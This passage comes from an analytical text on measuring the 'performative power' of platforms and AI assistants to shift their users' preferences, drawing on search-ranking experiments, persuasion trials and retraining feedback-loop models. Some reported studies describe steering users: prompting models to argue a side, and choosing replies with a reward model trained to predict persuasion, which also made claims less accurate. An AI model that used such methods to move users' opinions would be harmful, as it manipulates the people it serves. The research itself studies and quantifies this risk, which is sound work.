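A company that retrains on existing data fits people as they are. It might do better by allowing for its effect on them, and Hardt and colleagues prove that $P$ limits how much better. Let $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ be the model with the lowest loss on data from an earlier deployment, and $\theta_{\text{opt}}$ the performatively optimal model. Let $L_z$ be the loss's sensitivity to the data, which is the most that the loss on one record can change per unit of distance when the record changes. Then

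$$R\big(\theta_{\text{fit}},\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{fit}})\big)\;\le\;R\big(\theta_{\text{opt}},\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{opt}})\big)+4L_zP .$$

The proof starts from the fact that no available model can move the population's data more than $P$ from where they are now. The populations produced by any two models are therefore at most $2P$ apart, and a given model's loss differs between them by at most $2L_zP$. On the old data, $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ does at least as well as $\theta_{\text{opt}}$. Deployment can raise the loss of $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ by at most $2L_zP$ and lower the loss of $\theta_{\text{opt}}$ by at most the same amount, which gives the factor of 4. If the old data came from the model now in use, each loss changes by at most $L_zP$, and the factor falls to 2.

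The earlier example of programmers who come to like brief answers shows how loose the bound can be. The accurate forecast of 75 percent had a loss of 0.1875, and steering reduced the loss to 0.1833, a gain of about 0.004. If the company considers only forecasts from 70 to 85 percent, and no programmer switches against the general trend, the largest available effect is 2 percentage points, so $P=0.02$. With $L_z=0.7$, the bound is $4\times0.7\times0.02=0.056$, about 13 times the actual gain. If the company could issue any forecast from 0 to 100 percent, $P$ would be 0.15, $L_z$ would be 1 and the bound would be 0.6, more than the entire loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the bound need not be tight.

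It is most useful when $P$ is small. Hardt and colleagues compare a company with little performative power to a price taker, such as a wheat farmer who has to accept the market price because no single farm can change it. A company with $P=0$ can do no better than to fit its users' existing preferences. A company with high performative power resembles a price maker, such as a monopolist, and may gain by changing the conditions it faces. But high power doesn't guarantee a gain. An assistant might be able to change everyone's favourite colour without making their ratings any easier to predict.

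The proof also covers other objectives, as long as the company's loss is an average over records that doesn't change too sharply with the data. For example, the loss could be the negative of the time each user spends with the assistant.

### Outside options

The value of the service can limit $P$ itself. To show this, Hardt and colleagues use a model called strategic classification, in which people change their own data, at some cost, to get a favourable decision. Let $\gamma$ be what a favourable decision is worth to a participant and $\beta$ what the best alternative offers. The surplus is $\Delta\gamma=\max(0,\gamma-\beta)$, and nobody spends more than that on adapting. It follows that

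$$P\le 2L\,\Delta\gamma ,\qquad L=\sup_{x,x'}\frac{\operatorname{dist}(x,x')}{c(x,x')},$$

where $c(x,x')$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $x'$. This $L$ is the furthest anyone can move per unit of cost, and has nothing to do with the sensitivity $L_z$ in the steering bound.

Suppose a platform's recommendation is worth $100 a month to a video creator, and she could get $70 from another platform. She will spend up to $30 on adapting her videos. If each minute above or below her preferred length costs her $10, she will go at most three minutes in either direction. A new rule could therefore change the length of her videos by up to six minutes, from three above to three below, which matches the formula ($2\times0.1\times30$). If the other platform raises its offer to $90, the largest possible change falls to two minutes. At $100, the first platform has no power over the length of her videos,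 however large it is.

The argument suits creators who study a platform's rules and decide whether following them is worth the effort, but it suits an assistant's users less well. Someone who picks up a chatbot's phrases doesn't weigh the effort of changing, and if changing takes no effort, $L$ is infinite and the bound gives no limit. She may not notice the change, in which case she has no reason to look for an alternative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner concede that economists and sociologists have long criticized the assumption of a perfectly rational representative person, and that the sudden responses it predicts often don't match real behaviour. Outside options probably limit an assistant's power over deliberate choices more than its power over habits. In the same model, competition between companies also reduces power.

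### Why full personalization maximizes power

A rule that applies to everyone usually affects only some people. Suppose three creators would naturally make videos of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and each would change the length by up to three minutes to be recommended. The platform recommends only videos that meet a minimum length.

| Natural length (minutes) | With a minimum of 13 for all | With a personal minimum |
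|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 23 |
| Average change | 1 | 3 |

The common minimum moves only the second creator. The first would have to add eight minutes, which isn't worth it to her, and the third already complies. No other common minimum does better, because the creators are too far apart for one rule to move two of them. If the platform instead sets a separate minimum for each creator, it moves each one as far as she is willing to go.

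Hardt and colleagues prove this in general for strategic classification. If the platform can use any rule, including one based on each person's identity, $P$ equals the average of the furthest distance each participant would accept. It follows from the definition that giving the platform more actions can never lower $P$, because $P$ is a maximum over the available actions. The theorem is needed to show that full personalization reaches the highest value any set of rules could reach.

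A pooled assistant falls between the two cases, because it can treat people differently only as far as it can tell them apart from context or memory. Better memory would therefore tend to increase the company's power over its users, even if the company never used that power. The theorem doesn't predict whether those users would become more alike. The personal minimums in the table leave the creators exactly as far apart as before, and different minimums could have moved them closer together or further apart.

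### What an average distance leaves out

Five users have opinions at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from −5 to 5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 2. The table shows how five actions would affect these opinions.

| Action | New positions, in the same order | Average distance moved | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move everyone up by 1.2 | −0.8, 0.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
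| Bring everyone to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Double every position | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Move only the last user | −2, −1, 0, 1, −4 | 1.2 | 2.96 |
| Swap each user with her mirror image | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 2.4 | 2 |

Four of these actions give the same average distance, so any of them could be the reason for a $P$ of 1.2. One shifts the whole population, one makes its members identical, one polarizes it, and one moves a single person from 2 to −4 and leaves the others unchanged.

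Cases like that of the single user also occur in real conversations. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues describe a group of users who treated the assistant as a divine authority and gave it titles such as "goddess" or "Lord". Some still reasoned for themselves sometimes, while others gave up their own judgement on marriage, career changes and spiritual practice. A change this large in a very small minority would hardly affect an average over all users, so $P$ can be low even when individual capture is severe.

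The mirror-image swap has the largest average distance, though it leaves the distribution unchanged. Everyone except the user at 0 has reversed her opinion, but a survey that reported only totals would find no change. A developer who had removed user IDs from its training data couldn't detect the swap from the pool either.

These examples follow a general rule about the earth mover's distance $W_1$, also called the Wasserstein distance, and the same rule underlies the steering bound. One way to turn the old distribution into the new one is to move each person from her old position to her new one. The work this takes is the average distance that people move. There may be a cheaper way, but the least amount of work, which is what $W_1$ measures, can't be more than this. So for any action $f$, writing $\mathcal D$ for the present distribution and $\mathcal D_f$ for the one after the action,

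$$W_1(\mathcal D,\mathcal D_f)\;\le\;M(f)\;\le\;P .$$

For the first four actions, the Wasserstein distance is 1.2, the same as the average distance moved. For the swap, it is 0 because the distribution is the same before and after.

A low $P$ limits homogenization. If two people each move a certain distance, the gap between them can shrink by at most the sum of those distances, so the average gap between pairs of users can't fall by more than $2P$. Bringing all five users to 0 reduces their average gap from 2 to 0, which is within the limit of 2.4. The doubling action moves users the same average distance but increases the average gap to 4. A high $P$ therefore doesn't show whether a platform would make people more alike or less, so homogenization needs its own measure, such as the change in variance or in the average gap.

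Some platforms may care only about a total. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that decides whose posts people see in order to bring collective action to a target level. Showing people more about "high-type" users, roughly those most inclined to act, raises the total, and showing more about low types reduces it. The total depends on the mix of information in circulation, not on which users receive it. For such a platform, bringing the five users to 0 or doubling their positions would be useless, since neither changes the total, but both count fully towards $P$.

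### Power without use or harm

$P$ measures what a company could do, so a company that never tries to influence anyone can still have a high value. To study what a company actually did, researchers usually restrict the set of actions to a single one the company took, and the formula then gives the effect of that action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend the first use for looking ahead and the second for looking back.

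Neither use shows whether the effect was bad. An assistant that talks people out of a false belief about vaccines can change their views as much as one that talks them into it. Hardt and colleagues agree that power and harm are separate, and see $P$ as a way to flag cases for further investigation. They also describe how to make $P$ correspond more closely to harm, by recording data that matter to people's welfare, choosing a distance that reflects their welfare and including only actions the company takes.

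In strategic classification, the connection can be made exact. A company that fits existing data accepts people whose score gives them at least an even chance of being suitable. In a simple version of the model, a company that anticipates how people will respond sets its threshold higher by exactly $\Delta\gamma$. Someone at the old threshold then has to use up her whole surplus to be accepted. This harms her, and better outside options would reduce the harm. But the calculation requires knowing what people want and how much of a burden adapting is for them, and $P$ was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

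The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, applies a closely related concept to scientific models and predictions. He argues that their power is a problem only when it is out of proportion to their quality. His main example is a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which purported to show that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90 percent of GDP. Governments cited it to justify austerity before other economists found a spreadsheet error and flaws in its methods. By this standard, an assistant whose medical advice millions of people follow is a problem only if the advice isn't good enough to justify that influence. The standard seems right for questions with a correct answer, but it gives little guidance on tone or political taste, where there may be no independent measure of quality.

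$P$ can also miss some kinds of power entirely. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) describes platforms that watch their users and make and enforce rules for them, as well as influencing what they believe and want. A company that reads everyone's conversations without changing anyone's opinions has no performative power over opinions, but most of its users would still say it has some power.

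### Dependence on the chosen terms

Whoever chooses the distance and the actions has considerable control over the result. If the five users' scale ran from −50 to 50 instead of −5 to 5, every distance would be ten times as large. If the distance compared only how strongly people hold their opinions, ignoring which side they are on, the mirror-image swap would count as no change.

Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to make these choices in a given market, and warn that conclusions about harm depend on making them well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the legal relevance of $P$ depends on them too. In practice, the most useful response is to choose the set of actions cautiously. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues considered only modest changes to a page of search results, such as swapping two links, which a search engine could easily make. Since $P$ is a maximum over the set, the effect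 of any one action in it is a lower bound on $P$.

A high figure for performative power is good evidence that a company is powerful, but a low figure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the set of actions considered may leave out the most effective one. A company defending itself would prefer a short list of mild actions, so a regulator shouldn't let the company choose which actions are included.

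### One moment and many years

The most serious difficulty in applying performative power to assistants is that people may take years to pick up a preference, while Hardt and colleagues treat an action as a model the company deploys at one point in time. Suppose an assistant's style is 10 points away from its users' taste, and their taste moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards it between one retraining and the next. Their taste will have moved 1 point after one round and 8.8 points after 20 rounds with the same style, so a value of $P$ based on a single round would understate the long-run effect almost ninefold.

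In their experiment on search results, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that changing the results of one search doesn't affect what the same person clicks in later ones. They kept the changes small partly to make this plausible. The assumption is sensible for clicks, but it can't hold in a study of lasting preferences, where researchers are looking for effects on later behaviour.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accept part of this criticism. In their basic framework, deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before, but they refer to extensions that drop this assumption. They also say the framework doesn't adequately capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping effects, in which classifying people changes the categories themselves. If an assistant kept telling users that they were "visual learners", some might adopt the label and organize their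 studies around it. A survey written before the label became popular might have no question about it, so there would be no earlier answers to compare with later ones.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare each alternative with the search engine's current arrangement. Suppose an assistant has already brought the five users to 0, and they would now stay there whatever the company did. $P$ would then be 0, even though the company had caused the entire change. Van Basshuysen's baseline is a world in which nobody published the prediction. For an assistant, that would be a world in which the company never released it. Compared with that world, the five users have moved by 1.2 on average.

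The formula can also cover long-term effects. An action could be a sequence of releases, and the data could be people's opinions two years after the first one. Measuring the effect would then require an estimate of what those people would have thought without the assistant. Van Basshuysen admits that such estimates are difficult, and suggests statistical methods such as synthetic controls, which combine data from comparable unaffected groups to approximate what would have happened otherwise. It may be hard to find an unaffected group when hundreds of millions of people use the assistant.

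## How can a platform's power to steer its users be measured?

Experiments can only give a lower bound on $P$, the largest average change that any action available to a platform could cause, because no experimenter can try every such action. The bound is the average change caused by the action tested.

Most experiments compare averages, which understates the effect further. If $\bar z$ is the population's average now and $\bar z^{f}$ its average after action $f$, then

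$$\lvert \bar z^{f}-\bar z\rvert\;\le\;M(f)\;\le\;P .$$

The first inequality holds because movements in opposite directions cancel in the averages but not in $M(f)$, the average distance people move. In the rent-control example, presenting both sides moved individual users but not the average opinion, so an experimenter who compared averages would have found no effect. A clear difference between averages therefore shows that the platform has some power, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that it has none.

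### Position on a screen

Hardt and colleagues use the effect of screen position to bound $P$, a method they call discrete display design. A video platform might score every video for every viewer and show the top two, with the higher-scoring one in the better slot. The action set contains small changes to the scores, no larger than the biggest gap between any viewer's top two scores. One of those changes swaps the two videos for all viewers, so its effect is a lower bound on $P$.

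Suppose viewers watch a video 40 percent of the time when it is in the better slot and 25 percent of the time when it is in the worse one. The swap changes the probability of watching by 0.15, so $P$ is at least 0.15. If the distance adds up the changes over all videos, $P$ is at least 0.30, because the lost views must go to another video or to watching nothing.

The method lets researchers reuse position effects that others measured for different reasons. Hardt and colleagues take one from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who compared advertisements that narrowly won or missed the top slot. The top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per display, equal to 21 percent of the second slot's average click rate of about 2.3 percent.

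The bound assumes no interference, meaning that what the platform shows one viewer does not affect what others watch. Position studies estimate the effect of changing one person's screen, whereas $P$ concerns a change for everyone. If viewers pass videos on to their friends, the two effects could differ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect the assumption to hold for advertisements over short periods, since people rarely see one another's clicks. It is less plausible for an assistant, because colleagues share drafts and friends repeat what a chatbot told them.

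### An experiment on Google and Bing

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured position effects on search engines without the companies' help. They wrote a browser extension called Powermeter and recruited 85 people, personally or by email, to install it. The participants searched as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. At each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked one of seven arrangements at random and then showed the page in that arrangement. One arrangement left the page unchanged, and three swapped two of the top three results. Of the other three, one hid Google's Shopping box, one hid the box and the advertisements, and one hid the box and the advertisements and swapped the first two results.

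The extension recorded where people clicked but not what they searched for. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9 percent of them on Google.

Swapping the first two results on Google cut the click rate of the original first result from 43 to 24 percent. Moving it to third place lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points. For the participants' Google searches, $P$ is therefore at least 0.27 if the action set includes that move. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

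Whichever result was ranked first got the most clicks on average. Each ranking was therefore close to performatively stable, since a search engine that learned only from clicks would have kept the order it already had. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when moved there, so the clicks also carried some information about relevance.

The participants were a convenience sample, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people. But the European Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-position shift in Britain. Bigger changes would have made it harder to assume that one rearranged search doesn't affect later ones. For example, a Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation ended after a week because users reacted to the drop in quality.

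### From clicks to a rival's traffic

In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page, often by several places, and given its own a prominent box. To judge the harm to a rival, an investigator needs to know how much of its incoming traffic Google can redirect, which depends on more than the effect of position. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues offer an illustration that multiplies four numbers:

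$$0.8\times0.7\times0.8\times0.66\approx 0.30 .$$

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rival's referrals that come from Google Search | 0.8 | Assumption, close to a figure of up to 82% in the Commission's decision |
| Share of those that arrive while the rival is in the top two results | 0.7 | Assumption |
| Reduction because second place has less to lose | 0.8 | Assumption |
| Clicks that the first result loses | 0.66 | Measurement |

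On these numbers, Google could redirect about 30 percent of the rival's traffic. Only the last factor comes from the experiment, and it is the combined effect of adding the Shopping box and advertisements and moving the first result down one place, on searches where the box normally appears. Those searches made up 3.2 percent of the recorded events, or at most a few hundred clicks per arrangement. The 82 percent figure is also old. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner date it to 2012, which must be right, because the 2022 date in the experiment's report is five years after the decision the figure comes from.

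The total depends a good deal on the assumptions. If 40 percent of referrals arrived while the rival was in the top two, instead of 70 percent, it would fall to 17 percent. Keeping the 70 percent but using the plain swap's effect of 0.44 instead of 0.66 would give 20 percent. The calculation is more useful as a template than as an estimate, because an investigator could obtain the assumed factors from traffic data. The total is large only when a company has both a strong effect on its own pages and a large share of the traffic.

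The fine was imposed five years before performative power was defined, and the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024 on the Commission's own evidence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think the concept could also be applied to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint that Amazon "deliberately steers shoppers away" from offers outside its Buy Box. Performative power could measure the alleged steering, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider it an open question how the concept fits with existing law.

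### Persuasion trials

An assistant usually gives one answer instead of a ranked list, so there may be no positions to swap. The equivalent experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a model and compares their views afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of such trials, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

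The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and the August 2024 version moved it by 8.62. A direct comparison put the difference at 3.50 points. This figure is the most relevant to retraining because the two versions differed only in their post-training. The researchers estimate that a model with ten times the computing power of current ones would move opinion by only 1.59 points more.

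One part of the study shows what pooled data could do if a company set out to steer its users. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. The assistant then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points for open models, and it raised a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

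In a follow-up a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is a lot for a single conversation, so a developer who retrained the model after a month would still be collecting feedback from people whose opinions it had changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive to Americans than a generic one. These results are consistent with the theorem that full personalization maximizes power, because the theorem concerns people who adapt to a rule they know and doesn't specify how large the gain is for arguments. But they suggest that one good argument for everybody can account for most of an assistant's power over political opinions, at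 least within a single conversation. Argyle and colleagues saw no clear benefit from interaction, while Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

A company's reputation also affects these numbers. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried over three rounds to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they had reason to think it was politically biased. An assistant that openly pushed its views might therefore lose some of the power measured when users first encountered it.

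### Opinionated writing assistants

A language model can influence users who haven't asked it for an argument. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about a public issue while a program suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased these suggestions towards one side, and in a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards that side. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

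Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and that it occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. Warnings about possible bias made little difference. Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range, close to the 12 points out of 100 for an open attempt at persuasion, although the questions and participants differed too much for a close comparison.

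*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might work. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they chose from. The evidence is not strictly causal, and it comes from an assistant with strong opinions, so the explanation may not apply to ordinary predictive text. If this explanation is right, a user's freedom to reject suggestions limits the assistant's power less than one might expect, just as searchers could click the second result but mostly clicked the first.

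Each result bounds $P$ only for a certain population and a certain set of actions:

| Source | Population | Action the set must include | Lower bound on $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Google searches by 85 people | Swapping the first and third results | 0.27 in click probability |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British adults who discuss an issue with the assistant | Telling the assistant to argue for a position | 11.8 points out of 100 |
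| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same, when the assistant already argues for a position | Replacing one version of GPT-4o with the other | 3.5 points out of 100 |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants* | People writing about a public issue with autocomplete | Biasing the suggestions | About 0.5 on a 1–5 scale |

The search-engine finding concerns the mildest action, since a search engine reorders its results all the time. A regulator who counted only an assistant developer's routine changes would have to leave out the 11.8-point figure. The 3.5-point figure would also be excluded, because it comes from two versions that were instructed to persuade. Neither study shows how far a routine update moves the opinions of people whose assistant has no such instructions.

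### Scaling up to a population

To extend a bound from users to a wider population, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner multiply it by the share of people exposed. If a group $U'$ makes up a share $\alpha$ of a population $U$, then

$$P(U)\ge \alpha\,P(U'),$$

because people outside the group can't move by less than zero.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, about a sixteenth of the world's 8 billion people. If all of them discussed the same issue with an assistant that argued for one side, and responded as the British participants did, $P$ for the whole world would be at least $11.76/16\approx0.74$ points. About 0.3 points would remain after a month if the effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the follow-up. If only one user in ten raised the issue, the initial figure would be 0.07. Doubling the user base would double all these numbers.

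In this example, 500 million people would have moved by almost 12 points each, even though the average is only 0.74 points. The calculation leaves out anyone those people went on to persuade. Its weakest assumption is that users everywhere would respond like paid survey participants in Britain, who agreed to discuss politics and had no reason to distrust the assistant.

### What one experiment misses

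People talk to assistants repeatedly, but most trials measure the effect of one encounter. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 4 points remain a month later. If the effect keeps fading at that rate, each monthly conversation will eventually leave her about 17 points from where she started ($10/(1-0.4)$). If the 4 points are permanent, twelve monthly conversations could move her $10+11\times4=54$ points, unless she became harder to move. One follow-up measurement isn't enough to distinguish these cases. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reports that opinions and voting preferences shifted further as people were repeatedly exposed to similarly biased content, in experiments that included simulated search results and a simulated Alexa.

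A trial also holds the model fixed, so it leaves out retraining on the opinions the model has changed. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* examines part of this loop in the laboratory. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answer 33 percent of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them and 0.3 percent of the time when it agreed. Using the algorithm increased their own bias. A developer who trained the next version on their judgements would therefore pass on some of the algorithm's bias.

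In Hardt's formula for retraining, $b$ is the strength of the model's influence. Suppose a developer makes each new version 1 point warmer than users' ratings call for. The first version raises users' taste for warmth by $b$. The next starts from that higher taste and adds another point. As retraining continues, the total shift in taste approaches $b/(1-b)$.

| $b$ | Shift in taste after one version | Shift after many versions |
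|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 19 |

An experiment on a single version could easily fail to distinguish $b = 0.8$ from $b = 0.95$, though the eventual shifts differ almost fivefold. Measuring the loop therefore requires a precise estimate of $b$.

### Reading the feedback strength from three versions

Hardt proves that three successive versions of a model are enough to calculate $b$, if conditions hold still. With a penalty of strength $d$ on large predictions, each change in the model's predictions $f$ is $b/(1+d)$ times the change before it, so

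$$b=(1+d)\,\frac{f_3-f_2}{f_2-f_1}.$$

Suppose three successive versions predict that 50, 60 and 66 percent of users will prefer brief answers, and there is no penalty. The prediction rose by 10 points and then by 6, so $b=6/10=0.6$. The part of the response that doesn't depend on the model is $60-0.6\times50=30$ points, and retraining will settle at $30/(1-0.6)=75$ percent. The developer can calculate this after only two rounds of retraining. To estimate $b$ from many predictions, Hardt multiplies each one's latest change by its previous change, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared previous changes. The same approach works for yes-or-no outcomes such as thumbs ratings if the model affects the log-odds linearly.

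The calculation fails when something other than the model changes people's preferences between versions. The table shows what happens if the stable part of the response shifts from 30 points just before the third version, perhaps because more people have started using assistants on their phones. The true value of $b$ is 0.6 throughout.

| Shift in the stable part | Third version | Estimate of $b$ | Forecast of the end point | True end point |
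|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.6 | 75% | 75% |
| Up 2 points | 68% | 0.8 | 100% | 80% |
| Up 4 points | 70% | 1.0 | None | 85% |
| Down 4 points | 62% | 0.2 | 62.5% | 65% |

A drift of 4 points makes a feedback loop that settles look as if it never will. The problem gets worse as the loop nears its end point, because the model's own changes shrink while the drift doesn't. Changes made by the developer cause similar errors. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, so comparing the versions before and after it wouldn't isolate users' response to the model.

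### What a provider could run

Randomization can deal with drift because people in different groups live through the same changes in the world. The most informative design would divide users at random into two groups, start them on slightly different models, and retrain each model only on its own group's feedback. Hardt's analysis of drifting conditions implies that the gap between the two models is multiplied by $b/(1+d)$ each round, whatever the drift, provided it affects both groups equally. He uses this to prove that the effect of the starting model fades with retraining, but it would also provide a way to measure $b/(1+d)$.

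In the example with a 4-point upward drift, suppose a second group had started at 60 percent instead of 50. The first group's models would predict 50, 60 and 70 percent, and the second group's 60, 66 and 73.6 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 to 6 to 3.6 points, which gives the correct $b$ of 0.6 both times. This method requires training two models, each on half the feedback, and it fails if the groups influence each other a good deal.

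A cheaper method is to use a holdout group. The provider keeps a random sample of users on an old version for a year, then asks everyone to rate the same set of answers, written by neither version. If ratings run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, 10,000 people in each group give a standard error of about 0.35 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of 1 point. The comparison measures how much the newer versions changed people, but not how much of that change came from the feedback loop, since the versions will differ in other ways too. Some people in the holdout group may also switch to a rival because their model is outdated, and those who stay may not be typical.

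In a staggered release, the provider gives a new version to randomly chosen groups at different times. Comparing people who have used it for eight weeks with people who are about to get it would show whether the effect grows with exposure. The GPT-4o update went out far too fast for this comparison.

Each design depends on a record of who saw what. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that researchers need the prediction itself in the data to separate its influence from its accuracy, and that some randomness in the predictions helps. When a model's predictions are continuous and follow a fixed rule, researchers may be unable to tell from the data which part of the outcome the model caused. Assistants are easier to study in this respect because they usually choose their words partly at random and can give two people different answers to the same question. A provider that logged each answer and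 its probability would already have many small experiments under way. It would also have to follow the same people over time, which conflicts with removing user IDs from training data. A panel of volunteers who agreed to be followed would be a reasonable compromise.

### What outsiders could run

Independent researchers can't retrain a commercial assistant, so they can't run the two-group design on one, but they could adapt the browser extension. It could add a randomly chosen instruction to each volunteer's settings, such as a request for brief answers, instead of reordering links. After several months, the researchers could ask the volunteers to write something unaided and to choose between answers of different lengths. Each volunteer would have to keep the same instruction throughout, because choosing a new arrangement for every search, as the search experiment did, works only if effects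 don't last.

Researchers could also pay some people to stop using an assistant for a while, or compare opinions before and after a provider suddenly replaces a model. They could also run the whole feedback loop with an open model and a few thousand volunteers, split the volunteers into two groups, and retrain a separate copy of the model on each group's feedback. That would measure $b$ for the volunteers and the open model, but $b$ may be different for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

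If the law allowed it, a regulator could require a provider to keep a holdout group and share the results. This would cost the provider little compared with training a model, and it would give outsiders a measurement they can't make themselves. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large platforms that act as gatekeepers between businesses and their customers. *Digital Platforms, Power and Work*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes joint work by computer scientists and lawyers on whether platforms built on language models are gatekeepers in this sense.

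## When would a shared model make its users' preferences converge?

A platform can change its users greatly without making them more alike, so even a precise measurement of performative power doesn't establish whether their preferences would converge. Researchers have studied this question with mathematical models in which people and an assistant influence each other over many rounds. The models make different assumptions about what keeps people's preferences different in the first place, and most of their results depend on that assumption.

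### Confidence that grows as it circulates

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of $N$ members, one language model and $N-1$ users, who all estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the average rent in a city. In each round, every user makes a new measurement with some random error and combines all her measurements so far with the language model's latest estimate. The language model builds its next estimate from the users' estimates.

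Every estimate has a confidence attached (its precision, the reciprocal of its variance), and more confident estimates count for more. Let $\lambda_1$ be the language model's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ each user's trust in the language model. A trust of 1 takes the other side's confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 counts only a tenth of it. If one measurement is worth one unit of confidence and only the users measure, confidence develops as follows:

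$$q^{\text{user}}_{t+1} = (t+1) + \lambda_2\,q^{\text{model}}_t,\qquad q^{\text{model}}_{t+1} = (N-1)\,\lambda_1\,q^{\text{user}}_t .$$

A user in this loop double-counts evidence because she treats the language model's estimate as independent, although her own earlier estimate went into it. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers make a matching mistake when they train on people's preferences as if the model had not influenced them. Each round trip from users to language model and back multiplies the old confidence by $G=(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate.

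If $G$ is at most 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If $G$ exceeds 1, the probability that the estimates settle on the truth is zero. The published theorem is stated for the users' private estimates, but those always approach the truth as measurements accumulate, and the proof concerns the combined estimates. With $N=101$, meaning 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough to push $G$ above 1. At 0.11, $G$ is 1.21. Fifty round trips then multiply the confidence about 14,000-fold, while each user has made only 100 measurements, so later measurements carry little weight. At 0.09, $G$ is 0.81, and a user's confidence levels off at about five times what her own measurements justify.

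Qiu and colleagues call the outcome lock-in to a false belief, but this sounds worse than what they prove because they count any estimate that isn't exactly right as false. With 100 users and trust of 0.11, the weights on successive measurements shrink slowly enough that the final estimate is about as accurate as an average of 2,100 measurements. Its typical error is around 2 percent of the error in a single measurement, and would be no more than about 10 percent even with full trust on both sides. Lock-in does serious damage when the early evidence misleads everyone in the same way, or when the truth changes after the group has stopped responding to new evidence. The rent estimate, for example, would be very accurate for the year in which it froze but would miss later changes in rent.

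An extension of the theorem covers users whose levels of trust differ and change slowly. Lock-in still follows if the sum of $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ over all users stays far enough above 1. Suppose the language model's trust in each of 100 users is 0.11, and ten of them trust it fully while the other ninety have a trust of only 0.01. The sum is $0.11\times(10+0.9)\approx1.2$, so the whole group locks in, including the sceptics, because exponentially growing confidence eventually outweighs any fixed discount. Real sceptics would presumably discount more heavily once the model's certainty became implausibly high.

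### Does the number of users matter?

The factor $N-1$ makes the condition look very easy to meet for a popular assistant. It is there because the language model adds up the confidence of all its users. If it averaged them instead, its trust in each user would be $\lambda_1=c/(N-1)$, where $c$ is its total trust in the whole group. The condition $G>1$ then becomes

$$(N-1)\cdot\frac{c}{N-1}\cdot\lambda_2 = c\,\lambda_2 > 1,$$

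and population size drops out.

| Number of users | Trust needed on both sides if the model adds | Trust users need if the model averages ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 100 | above 0.1 | above 1 |
| 1 million | above 0.001 | above 1 |
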